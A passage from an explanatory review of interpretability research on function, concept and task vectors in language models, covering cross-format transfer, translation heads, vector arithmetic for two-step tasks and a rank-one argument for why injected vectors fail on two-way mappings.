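These two values add up to 1, so if the first is 0.90, the second is 0.10, which looks nearly orthogonal even though the relation part is completely shared. Real vectors won't be this tidy, but the example shows that a large format part can hide a shared relation part, and that cosine similarity mostly reflects the larger part.

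Another of their experiments suggests that the function-vector heads do carry something usable between formats. They took a head's average output in one format and patched it into prompts in another format, whose demonstrations no longer followed any rule. In open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 when its output came from French prompts and by 0.23 when it came from multiple-choice prompts. In multiple-choice prompts, outputs from open-ended prompts raised that probability by at most 0.02.

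### Choosing heads by similarity

Researchers select function-vector heads by their effect on the model's answer. Opiełka and colleagues wanted to know whether other heads represent the concept consistently across formats, regardless of their effect on the answer. To find out, they used representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method for comparing patterns of brain activity.

The analysis scores one head at a time. It starts with the head's output at the last position of each of the 1,050 prompts and computes the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. Each pair also gets a label, which is 1 if the two prompts show the same concept and 0 if they don't. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

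$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(\text{similarities of outputs},\ \text{same-concept labels}\big)$$

For example, four prompts might show antonyms and plurals, each once in English and once as multiple choice. These prompts form six pairs, two of which share a concept. A head scores highly if its outputs are most similar within those two pairs. It scores badly if its outputs are much the same for both multiple-choice prompts, even though one shows antonyms and the other plurals.

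Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top five heads in the two rankings had none in common in any of the four models. The top 20 had between zero and four in common.

The zeros mean that the two criteria don't pick out the same heads, but not that a head can't satisfy both, because two short lists drawn at random from over a thousand heads would also rarely overlap. Further down, the two rankings are somewhat related. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 heads by each criterion have 28 in common, compared with about ten expected by chance.

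Concept vectors still carry some information about format. In Llama 3.1 70B, their average similarity within a question type was 0.55, compared with 0.90 for function vectors. In all four models, concept vectors grouped prompts more by concept and less by question type than function vectors did.

### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested the two kinds of vector on prompts with conflicting demonstrations. Each prompt has three demonstrations of a concept such as antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, and then a query. Without any vector, the model tends to translate the query. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet".

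They then added an antonym vector at the last position. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16, "bland" +6 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8, "bland" +3 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27, "frais" +5, "fade" +5 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9, "bland" +3 |
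| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12, "bland" +4 |

The French function vector keeps the antonym relation. "Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which can both mean "sweet", and "frais" and "fade" mean "fresh" and "bland". These are nearly the same answers as in the English row, but in French. The vector from multiple choice does fail, since none of the tokens it raised most is an opposite of "salty".

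It is odd that the vector favoured a bracket, because the sample multiple-choice prompt that Opiełka and colleagues print already has the opening bracket, and only the letter is missing. If the vector merely favoured the next token of its source prompts, it should have favoured a letter. Perhaps it carries something more like "answer with a letter in brackets", so in a prompt with no bracket the model starts by writing one.

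This is a single query, and the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 in this model, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs unscaled. If format makes up most of a function vector, a large multiplier could exaggerate the vector's effect. But the averages over 100 prompts per concept show the same pattern. Function vectors from multiple-choice demonstrations often lost their effect in these prompts, while concept vectors more often kept a positive effect. The source format also affected the model's full set of token probabilities less with concept vectors than with function vectors.

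Function vectors increased French answers substantially only in the two larger models. Vectors from Spanish prompts did so almost as much as vectors from French prompts. Opiełka and colleagues take this to mean that the vector carries a general signal for translation or a foreign language. The test prompt contains French translations, which could explain why the answers were in French rather than another language.

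Whether the leftover format is a fault depends on how the vector will be used. Demonstrations in French show that the answers should be in French, and a vector that keeps this may be more faithful to them than one that drops it. The same goes for the bracket, since the prompted model would answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. But the format is a hindrance to someone who wants to use the relation in a new setting.

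### What concept vectors can't do

Concept vectors seem to solve that problem, but they steer the model less. When the source and test prompts had the same format, function vectors gave the larger gains, as with the 56 and 49 points for "sweet". In zero-shot prompts, concept vectors had almost no effect.

That second result means a concept vector can't replace the demonstrations in a prompt, which is what an extracted vector is usually for. The "salty" prompt already contains three pairs of English opposites, so the vector only has to strengthen that relation against the translations. With no demonstrations, there was no relation to strengthen. In a variant with Spanish opposites followed by Spanish-to-English translations, concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish opposite more likely, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), so the vector evidently supplied the relation "opposite"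 while the language came from the prompt.

The researchers offer two explanations. The concept heads might detect the task and pass that information to the function-vector heads, which then carry it out. Or the concept heads might be a backup that ordinary in-context learning doesn't use. The second explanation would be consistent with patching never having identified them, even between formats, but neither has been tested directly yet.

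These results are consistent with those from the 20 templates. Todd and colleagues tested whether a vector from one layout works in others, and all of their layouts were open-ended. Opiełka and colleagues tested whether different formats produce the same vector, and they included a multiple-choice format, in which the model has to compare options and name one. A function vector can work across many similar prompts and still differ from the vector that another kind of prompt would produce.

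### Demonstrations and written instructions

Unlike a multiple-choice prompt, an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" sets a task without demonstrations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues compared function vectors extracted from demonstrations with those extracted from instructions.

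Most of the recipe works unchanged for instructions, but the corrupted prompt has to be different because an instruction has no outputs to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with unrelated text of about the same length and probability: random-looking strings of tokens, snippets of Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks. For example, "Create an opposing term" might become "Provide the plural version". A larger model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task.

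They tested about 50 tasks, mainly on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. With the instructions themselves in the prompt, the two instruction-tuned models averaged 83% and 85%. These models could therefore follow the instructions, but the vectors captured only part of the instructions' effect.

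Each vector used 20 heads. The demonstration and instruction vectors shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones, compared with less than one expected by chance. On average, the demonstration heads had two to five times the effect of the instruction heads, which suggests that the information from an instruction is spread over more of the network. If so, the sum of 20 heads will leave out more of an instruction than of a set of demonstrations.

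Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four models. The exception was the base 8-billion-parameter model, where the standard injection layer worked poorly for both vectors. Davidson and colleagues also tried adding the same vector twice, and this sometimes did about as well as the combination, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger injection. Doubling fell further short of the combination when they picked the best layers for each model, and when they tested a vector in the kind of prompt it hadn't come from. Some of the benefit probably comes from the two vectors holding different information, but the experiments don't show how much.

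Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, selecting heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and taking those heads' average outputs from the other. Vectors that combined instruction-selected heads with outputs from demonstrations mostly worked better than the reverse. They infer that following instructions relies on heads that also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

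Comparisons across training stages support the idea that the ability to learn from demonstrations develops first. Vectors from demonstrations worked in base models, whereas vectors from instructions were much more effective after instruction tuning. In the OLMo 2 models, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, but hardly at all after the final stage, reinforcement learning.

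A later paper, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), found that instructions and examples share 73% of what it calls lexical task heads, and that these heads produce the same outputs for both kinds of prompt. This conflicts less with Davidson and colleagues' result than it seems to, because the later paper defines its heads differently and collects a separate set for each task, whereas Davidson and colleagues rank heads by their average effect over all tasks. Whether instructions and examples use the same heads may therefore depend on which heads one counts.

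### Translation vectors and the target language

In translation, the target language is part of the task. Demonstrations such as "house → maison" show that the answer should have the same meaning as the input and be in French. A vector could keep one of these requirements without the other.

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made vectors from English-French, English-German and English-Spanish word pairs in three multilingual models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then added each vector to zero-shot prompts for 120 English words and checked how the model ranked the correct translations in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, as next tokens. Translations in all ten languages moved up. For "password" in Gemma 2 2B, the Italian "parola" gained 11 percentage points, the Spanish "contraseña" 3 and the Russian "пароль"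 just under 1, although neither Italian nor Russian was a source language.

Removing the vector's direction from the model's hidden states lowered the ranking of correct translations, in other languages as well as the source language, but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most three points. Six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for every language pair.

Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word that climbs from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from being the output. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a French vector makes a model translate into Japanese, and GPT-J did produce French when given its French vector. But it does suggest that the vector keeps "translate" better than "into French". Nothing in French demonstrations should make a model rank an Italian word higher, so the vector is unfaithful to them to that extent.

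The way the recipe selects heads probably contributes to this. The outputs of a shuffled English-French prompt are still French, so a head that only signals "French" adds nothing that the shuffled prompt lacks. It therefore gets a low score and stays out of the vector.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, avoided the problem by corrupting the output language and the meaning separately. They used whole sentences in 20 translation directions between English and ten other languages. One set of corrupted prompts had correct translations, but into a mixture of wrong languages. The other had outputs in the right language that were unrelated to the inputs, much as in a shuffled prompt. Using the two sets, they found largely different heads, which they call language heads and translation heads.

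They averaged the outputs of each group and added the averages back at the heads' own layers for every generated token. With about 1% of the heads from each group, Gemma 3 12B translated a bare sentence roughly as well as one with a written instruction. Either group alone gave poor results.

The two parts can also come from different sources. When Lasnier and colleagues combined the language vectors from one translation direction with the translation vectors from another, the model still translated into the language specified by the language vectors, with little loss of quality. The main exception was Wolof, which the model handles badly anyway. When they decoded the vectors of the leading heads in a smaller Gemma model, the language vector for French gave words such as "French" and "Québec", while the translation vector gave a jumble of tokens from many languages.

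So the models form a usable signal for the target language, but shuffling the outputs is a poor way to find it. Anyone who needs a translation vector to keep its target language should also use source prompts in which the language is wrong.

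## Tasks made of two steps

In the translation experiments of Lasnier and colleagues, a single answer has to match both the meaning and the target language. In other tasks, one step uses the result of another. To give the capital of the last country in a list, a model has to pick out that country and then recall its capital. A vector extracted from demonstrations of the whole task might keep both steps or only one. Researchers have also tried to build such a vector by combining separate vectors for "last item" and "capital". One of these approaches could well work in a model where the other fails.

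### One vector for the whole task

Todd and colleagues tested eight tasks of this kind. A typical query is "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and the right answer is "Paris". They extracted a function vector for each whole task and added it to zero-shot prompts. This time they scored all queries, including those the prompted model gets wrong.

| What to do with the last word | GPT-J, ten demonstrations | GPT-J, vector | Llama 2 70B, ten demonstrations | Llama 2 70B, vector |
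|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 67% | 43% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 99% | 93% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 81% | 91% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 84% | 13% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 98% | 93% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 98% | 69% |
| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 67% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 49% | 34% |

The ordinary past-tense vector, for single verbs, was already weak, restoring only 19.7% of GPT-J's successes. On the list version, GPT-J dropped from 89% to 18%, so the vector restored at most 20% of its successes (18 divided by 89), and possibly less, because some of the right answers may be to queries that the prompted model got wrong. Having to find the last word first therefore seems to explain almost none of the drop. Capitalising follows the same pattern at a higher level, with 70.5% for single words and at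 most 70% for lists.

The extra step does make the vector less effective on other tasks. The share of GPT-J's successes that the vector restores falls from 83% to at most 47% for capitals, from 47% to at most 31% for plurals, and from 48% to at most 8% for antonyms. The first-letter vector does about as well as the demonstrations, though the two may succeed on different queries.

In Llama 2 70B, most of the losses shrink or disappear, so a single vector can evidently hold both steps. French is the exception, at 13% against 84%. Todd and colleagues also got low scores for translating single words into French with this model, so the list may not be the cause.

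These published scores count all wrong answers alike, so they don't show which step failed. If the model answered "France" to the list above, it would have found the right country but not named its capital, whereas "Rome" would be the capital of the wrong country. A breakdown of the errors would be more informative about the vector than accuracy is.

### Steps that the prompted model misses

With demonstrations in its prompt, GPT-J names the right capital for only 32% of the lists, so most of its failures on that task occur before anyone extracts a vector.

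*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined such failures in 12 open models without using vectors. The study assigned made-up symbols to simple operations, so the models had to learn their meanings from the prompt. An asterisk before two words means that each is replaced by its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means that they are swapped, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". With both symbols, "* Eager Proud #" becomes "Humble Listless". Each prompt mixed demonstrations of the single operations with a few of the combination, and the query always required the combination.

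More demonstrations of the combination helped, but more demonstrations of the single operations mostly made the models worse. Llama 13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% when the number of demonstrations for each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed just one operation on a query that needed two, and they became more likely to perform whichever operation the prompt showed more often.

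Writing out the intermediate result did not reliably fix the errors. For the query "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step, but then applied both operations instead of only the swap and ended with "Respect Grow". Numbering the steps and marking the missing ones in the single-operation demonstrations with question marks helped more, raising accuracy from 81% to 87% in Llama 2 70B and from 71% to 88% in the larger of two Mistral models. The models could apparently perform the operations but had trouble telling which demonstrations belonged to which step.

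A vector extracted from one of these prompts might encode "give the opposites" but not the swap, and still be faithful to the prompted model if that model gives only the opposites.

Even a model that can do each step separately may fail to combine them. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often models get the combination wrong on queries where they get both steps right. On four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion. Models that reason before answering did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same period that answers directly. These figures are a year or more old, but most experiments with extracted vectors use models nearer in size to the smaller Llama models.

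Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate result inside Llama 3 3B by decoding its hidden states into words layer by layer. When the task was to give the Spanish antonym of an English word, the English antonym usually appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish one. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even when the model gave the right year. The model seems to have gone straight from film to year. Decoding can miss information stored in another form, but a second decoding method and a causal test gave similar results.

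A model may therefore do in one step what a person would see as two. Even if a vector from the film task reproduces the prompted model's answers well, we shouldn't expect it to split neatly into "find the director" and "find the birth year".

### Finding what a "not" negates

Testing only on queries that the prompted model gets right removes the model's own failures from the comparison. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, did this with sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation word. Another was to find the scope, the part of the sentence that the negation affects, with the negation word already marked. Here the expected scope is "not call customer service often". One version of the scope task asks only for the last word, "often", so the model has to work out the scope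 and then select a word from it.

The researchers extracted function vectors and task vectors from GPT-J and a newer model, Qwen3-4B. For the negation word, the vectors reproduced about 90% of GPT-J's successes and 80% of Qwen3's. For scope, they reproduced between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the form of the answer.

Since the prompted model had answered all of these queries correctly, the drop must come from the extraction or the injection. It may partly be because most of the scope answers are several words long, but the version with a one-word answer did poorly too. On that version, however, the prompted models got only 25% and 33% of all queries right, while a simple heuristic got 57%. Some of their right answers may have come from a shortcut or from luck, in which case there was no consistent idea of scope for a vector to record.

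Task vectors did better on scope than function vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this may be because a task vector overwrites earlier computations that point to the wrong answer.

The scope results are compatible with Tikhonov and colleagues' suggestion that a complex task needs several subtask vectors. A scope has a beginning and an end, and the model may need different information to start the answer than to stop it. Yanaka and Yamamoto added the same function vector at every token of a longer answer.

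### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If one vector doesn't hold a whole task well, it might be possible to assemble a better one. Todd and colleagues used three simpler list tasks to build the vector for "capital of the last country":

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Last-Copy gives "France", First-Capital gives "Rome" and First-Copy gives "Italy". In the formula, these three vectors and the new one form the corners of a parallelogram.

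It's easiest to see why this might work by supposing that every vector is a sum of a selection part $s$ and a transformation part $t$. Then

$$(s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

The subtraction is needed to remove "first" and "copy" from the sum of Last-Copy and First-Capital. The calculation is exact only if the parts are independent. If the model represents "capital" differently when finding the last country than when finding the first, the result will lack that difference.

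The table gives the accuracy of the summed vectors on zero-shot prompts, with the accuracy of the prompted model in brackets.

| What to do with the last word | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 7% (25%) | 17% (53%) | 47% (67%) |
| Capitalise | 76% (91%) | 70% (94%) | 95% (99%) |
| Country to capital | 60% (32%) | 37% (86%) | 94% (81%) |
| English to French | 6% (45%) | 12% (75%) | 17% (84%) |
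| Present to past | 29% (89%) | 24% (96%) | 94% (98%) |
| Singular to plural | 29% (90%) | 53% (89%) | 69% (98%) |
| Capitalised first letter | 95% (75%) | 89% (85%) | 68% (67%) |
| Product to company | 41% (35%) | 60% (47%) | 34% (49%) |

The most striking result is for the capitals task in GPT-J. With the sum, the model gets 60% of the lists right, nearly twice as many as with the full demonstrations and four times as many as with the vector extracted from those demonstrations (15%). Perhaps GPT-J has trouble identifying the combined task from its demonstrations but can clearly identify each of the three simpler tasks. Whatever the reason, the sum seems to improve on the prompt's effect rather than reproduce it faithfully.

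The repair doesn't work in Llama 2 13B. The demonstrations score 86% there and the extracted vector 73%, but the sum scores only 37%. French fails in all three models. This may be because the recipe for function vectors tends to leave out the heads that signal the target language, as the translation experiments suggested, so none of the vectors contains that signal and adding them can't restore it.

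If the parts were independent, the sum would equal the vector extracted from the whole task, and the two would score the same. In Llama 2 70B, the scores differ by at most 4 points on seven of the eight tasks. In GPT-J, they differ by 45 points on capitals. Equal scores don't prove that two vectors are equal, but the largest model behaves much more as the formula predicts than the smaller ones do.

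### Is selecting a word separate from changing it?

Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because selecting a word and transforming it rely on different mechanisms. Later work on attention heads supports part of this.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied prompts containing a list of objects and a question, such as which one is a fruit. An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier position by comparing a vector at the current position, its "query state" (unrelated to the query in a demonstration prompt), with vectors at those earlier positions. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they found 79 heads whose query states encode what to look for. When they copied these states from a prompt about finding a fruit into one about finding a vehicle, the model answered with the fruit in the new list 86%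 of the time.

Disabling the 79 filter heads reduced accuracy to 22.5% on queries the model had previously answered correctly, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. The same number of function-vector heads, tested in the same way as the filter heads, redirected the model's choice in only 0.2% of cases. So the heads that search a list by meaning are not the ones researchers use to build function vectors.

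That doesn't quite settle the matter for "last". The test copied query states, whereas a function vector consists of head outputs, and an output could still specify what other heads search for. Filter heads also respond mainly to meaning and hardly to position. In tasks that ask for the first or last matching item, the copied states transferred poorly to other tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues think this suggests that the search criterion is mixed with other information about the task. The separation therefore looks less clear for the kind of selection that Todd and colleagues tested.

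How the model selects an item also depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. If the question comes first, the model can mark matching items as it processes them, and copying the query states then has almost no effect. Demonstrations also come before the query's list, but a vector added at the final token arrives after the model has processed the list, too late to produce such marks. This could be a problem for "find the fruit", but probably less so for "last", since the model can't mark an item as last until the list ends.

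Transformation is not fully separate from selection either. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a second list, which contained the same words in another form. They found that one group of heads copies a word's tokens from the first list and another copies its meaning. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the meaning group made the model worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying or uppercasing. Disabling the literal group ruined its copying of nonsense, but it could still translate.

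How the model retrieves a word therefore depends on the task the word is used for. In the parallelogram, the vectors for "last" and "first" both come partly from copying tasks, so they may cause the model to retrieve words in a way that suits copying better than translation. That would fit the failures with French and antonyms in GPT-J, but not the success with capitals, which also requires the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues did not test function vectors on these lists, so the connection is a guess.

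### Sums of vectors from other methods

The sum is also simpler when neither step involves selecting a word, because there is nothing to subtract. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, added a vector for antonyms to one for French translation and tested whether Llama 3 8B would produce French antonyms of English words. They trained each vector on ten input-output pairs rather than extracting it from demonstrations. Training adjusted the vector's values until the model gave the right answers, with a penalty that kept most of the values small. They then injected it at the fourth layer.

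| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32% | 55% |
| German antonym | 24% | 55% |
| French synonym | 64% | 77% |
| German synonym | 60% | 78% |

These scores count only exact matches with the expected word. The antonym results are better than they look, because each step also produces errors on its own. On single tasks, the antonym vector scored 51% and the French vector 80%. If the two steps succeeded independently of each other, about 41% of the French antonyms would be right ($0.51 \times 0.80$), and the summed vector scored 32%. For German, the expected score is 32% and the actual score was 24%. Adding the vectors therefore lost some accuracy beyond the errors of the separate steps, but not much.

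The synonym results are weaker evidence of composition, although the scores are higher. The synonym vector scored only 35% by itself, so a model that had to find an English synonym and then translate it should rarely reach 64%. A translation of the original word probably often counts as a translation of its synonym too, so the model could succeed without finding a synonym first.

These vectors are hard to compare with demonstrations. In this study, ten demonstrations gave 0% on antonyms, whereas Yanaka and Yamamoto got 65% from the older GPT-J, so there was probably a problem with the prompts or the scoring. And because Nguyen and colleagues trained the vectors on correct answers, even perfect accuracy from their sum would show only that the model can respond to two added vectors.

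Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, extracted their vectors from demonstrations. Their models judge whether a description fits an image. One vector might come from demonstrations about colour and another from demonstrations about material. Across ten pairs of attributes in computer-generated scenes, IDEFICS-8B averaged 73.5% with three demonstrations of the combined task, 68.5% with a vector extracted from such demonstrations, and 66.5% with the sum of the two single-attribute vectors. Sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors averaged 39%.

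On average, the summed vectors scored only slightly lower than a single vector extracted for the whole task, but results varied a lot between pairs of attributes and between repeated runs. With three attributes, the sum scored 96% for colour, size and material, against 86% for the whole-task vector, but only 52% against 77% for shape, colour and position. These tasks also combine conditions that must all hold at once, so it makes no difference whether the model checks the colour or the material first.

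### Why a sum has no order

For some tasks the order does matter, and there an ordinary sum runs into a limit that better vectors can't remove. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes the basic fact in describing one of its baselines: a sum of steering vectors is the same in any order. If $a$ is a vector for "add 10" and $b$ a vector for "double", then injecting both at one layer gives

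$$h + a + b = h + b + a$$

One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks is to add 10 to a number and then double it, which turns 699 into 1418. Doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1408. With the summed vector, the model receives the same input for both tasks, so it will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong. It may tend to apply the steps in a particular order, perhaps because of its training, but that order can't come from the sum.

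For many pairs of steps, the order doesn't affect the answer. Translating a word and then taking the opposite usually gives the same result as taking the opposite first. Similarly, taking the last country in a list and then its capital gives the same city as replacing every country with its capital and then taking the last one. But the order can matter if the country is selected by something other than its position, such as alphabetical order. If the task is to give the capital of the country that comes last in the alphabet, the model should take Peru from "Norway, Peru" and answer "Lima". If it replaced the countries with their capitals first, it would have "Oslo, Lima" and answer "Oslo".

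The successful sums described so far all involve steps that give the same result in either order. They show that a sum can indicate which operations to perform, but not that it can indicate their order. A sum also doesn't always make the model apply both conditions. When Sen Sharma and colleagues added the filter heads' query states for "fruit" and "vehicle", the model looked for an item that was either a fruit or a vehicle, and succeeded 65% of the time.

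The limit applies to adding vectors, not to all extracted vectors. Demonstrations of "add 10, then double" and "double, then add 10" have different answers, so the model can form different states from them, and a vector extracted from either prompt can reflect the difference. Prompted models sometimes apply one step to the result of another. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined demonstrations of addition in which every answer is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and found that models split the task into ordinary addition and a correction to the result.

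Injecting the two vectors at different layers would also break the symmetry. If $F$ stands for the layers between the two injections, the results are

$$F(h + a) + b \quad \text{and} \quad F(h + b) + a$$

and these generally differ. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) recounts earlier findings that several vectors can interfere destructively at one layer and that separate layers work better. Nguyen and colleagues argue for a single layer, because an earlier injection changes the states that a later one has to work with. That change is a nuisance when the vectors should act independently, but a sequence of steps needs something like it. The earlier findings concern combined behaviours rather than ordered steps, so it remains open whether a model would carry out the steps in the order of the layers. Reasoning problems would pose a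 further difficulty, since the steps themselves can change from one question to the next.

Xiong and colleagues cite a proof by Dong and colleagues that, in a simplified setting, a vector injected by addition can express only a very restricted, "rank-one" kind of rule, even if it was extracted from the whole task. This becomes a problem for mappings that run in both directions.

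## Tasks that run in both directions

Swapping the case of letters turns "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". The right operation depends on the input's case, so a vector that carried only "make uppercase" would fail on half the queries. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues built a set of such tasks by mixing demonstrations of a mapping with demonstrations of its reverse. A typical prompt is "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", and the right answer is "d". They call these bijection tasks because each item in a pair maps to the other.

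### Scores in one direction and in both

They extracted task vectors from LLaMA 7B using Hendel and colleagues' method, with ten demonstrations per prompt. In the table, "forward" means from the first item to the second.

| Pair | Forward, prompt | Forward, vector | Reverse, prompt | Reverse, vector | Both, prompt | Both, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
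| English, French | 83% | 84% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English, Italian | 84% | 78% | 82% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English, Spanish | 92% | 88% | 89% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present, "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 100% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present, past | 98% | 91% | 99% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Present, past participle | 82% | 82% | 94% | 65% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular, plural | 88% | 78% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

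Letter case is the clearest example. The prompted model makes no mistakes, and vectors for the separate directions are nearly as good, but the vector for the mixed task scores only 55%. With that vector, the model can still output the right letter but in the wrong case. It seems to keep the instruction to give a form of the letter but lose the rule for choosing upper or lower case.

In most other rows, the prompted model already does poorly when the prompt shows both directions. It converts verbs to the past tense or back almost perfectly when the prompt shows one direction, but gets only 52% when the prompt shows both. The vector then scores 33%, about 65 points below the one-way scores, but some 46 of those points were lost before the vector was extracted. Averaged over the eight pairs, the prompted model scores 92% in one direction and 69% in both, and the vector scores 42%.

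Dong and colleagues describe the vector's two-way scores as near chance, which they put at 50%. That is a little high for words, because the vectors make mistakes even when the task runs in only one direction. If the model with the vector always worked in one direction, or picked one at random, it would get about half of its usual one-way score. For the eight pairs, that comes to 42% on average, the same as the observed average. The match is partly luck, since individual rows differ by up to 14 points and a few words have the same form on both sides. But it suggests that the vector carries little or no usable information about which direction a query needs.

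The vector worked much better on two tasks. It scored 98% on copying a letter, compared with 100% for the prompt, and 73% on antonyms, compared with 83%. Dong and colleagues have a theory that predicts both the failures and these exceptions.

### A demonstration blended from the others

The theory starts from a much simpler problem than language. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and each output is $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. The prompt gives the model $n$ pairs, and the model has to predict the output for a new input, so it needs some estimate of $W$.

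The transformer is simpler too. It uses linear attention heads, which use their raw scores directly instead of converting them into positive weights that add up to 1, as ordinary heads do. This makes the algebra tractable. The only other component is the residual stream.

Suppose first that every demonstration occupies one position, with $x_i$ in one half of the state and $y_i$ in the other. Earlier work had shown that the best single layer then makes the prediction

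$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x) = \frac{1}{n}\,YX^\top x$$

up to a scale factor, where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the demonstrated inputs and outputs. Each demonstrated output counts in proportion to how well its input lines up with the query. The formula also has a more familiar interpretation. If one starts with $W = 0$ and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the demonstrations, the new estimate of $W$ is proportional to $YX^\top$.

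In a real prompt the input, the arrow and the output sit at separate positions. Dong and colleagues imitate this with an empty position for each arrow, and prove that the training objective has solutions of a particular form. In these solutions, the first layer merges each input with its own output, which restores the one-position layout. It also fills the arrow positions with weighted sums of all the demonstrations. For a given arrow the result is

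$$z = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 X\beta \\ \alpha_2 Y\beta \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\beta$ is a list of $n$ weights and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are fixed numbers. This state has an input half and an output half, just like a merged demonstration. When the researchers trained small linear transformers of up to three layers, the learned weights closely matched the predicted pattern.

From this they conjecture that an injected task vector works as a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. Such a blend might lose the direction of a two-way task. If "a → A" and "B → b" are blended with equal weights, the blended input and output are each half lowercase and half uppercase, so the change of case cancels out. Unequal weights would leave some of the change, but then one direction would dominate.

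Their formal argument doesn't need equal weights. A zero-shot prompt with an injected vector contains one demonstration, so the sum in the prediction formula has one term. Leaving out the scale factors, the model predicts

$$\hat y = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top x$$

The product $(X\beta)^\top x$ is a single number, so the prediction always lies along the line through $Y\beta$. The query can change only the prediction's length and sign. A matrix that sends everything to one line has rank one. With ten separate demonstrations, the model adds up ten such matrices, and their sum can have rank up to ten.

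### Why a rank-one matrix can't swap a pair

Every rank-one matrix has the form $W = ab^\top$ for some non-zero vectors $a$ and $b$. Suppose that $W$ sends $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ to $x$, where neither is zero. Then

$$y = Wx = a\,(b^\top x), \qquad x = Wy = a\,(b^\top y)$$

The terms in brackets are numbers, so $x$ and $y$ both lie along $a$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. It follows that

$$x = Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = cy = c^2x$$

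So $c^2 = 1$, which means $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both cases are possible, since $xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ leaves $x$ unchanged and its negative maps $x$ to $-x$.

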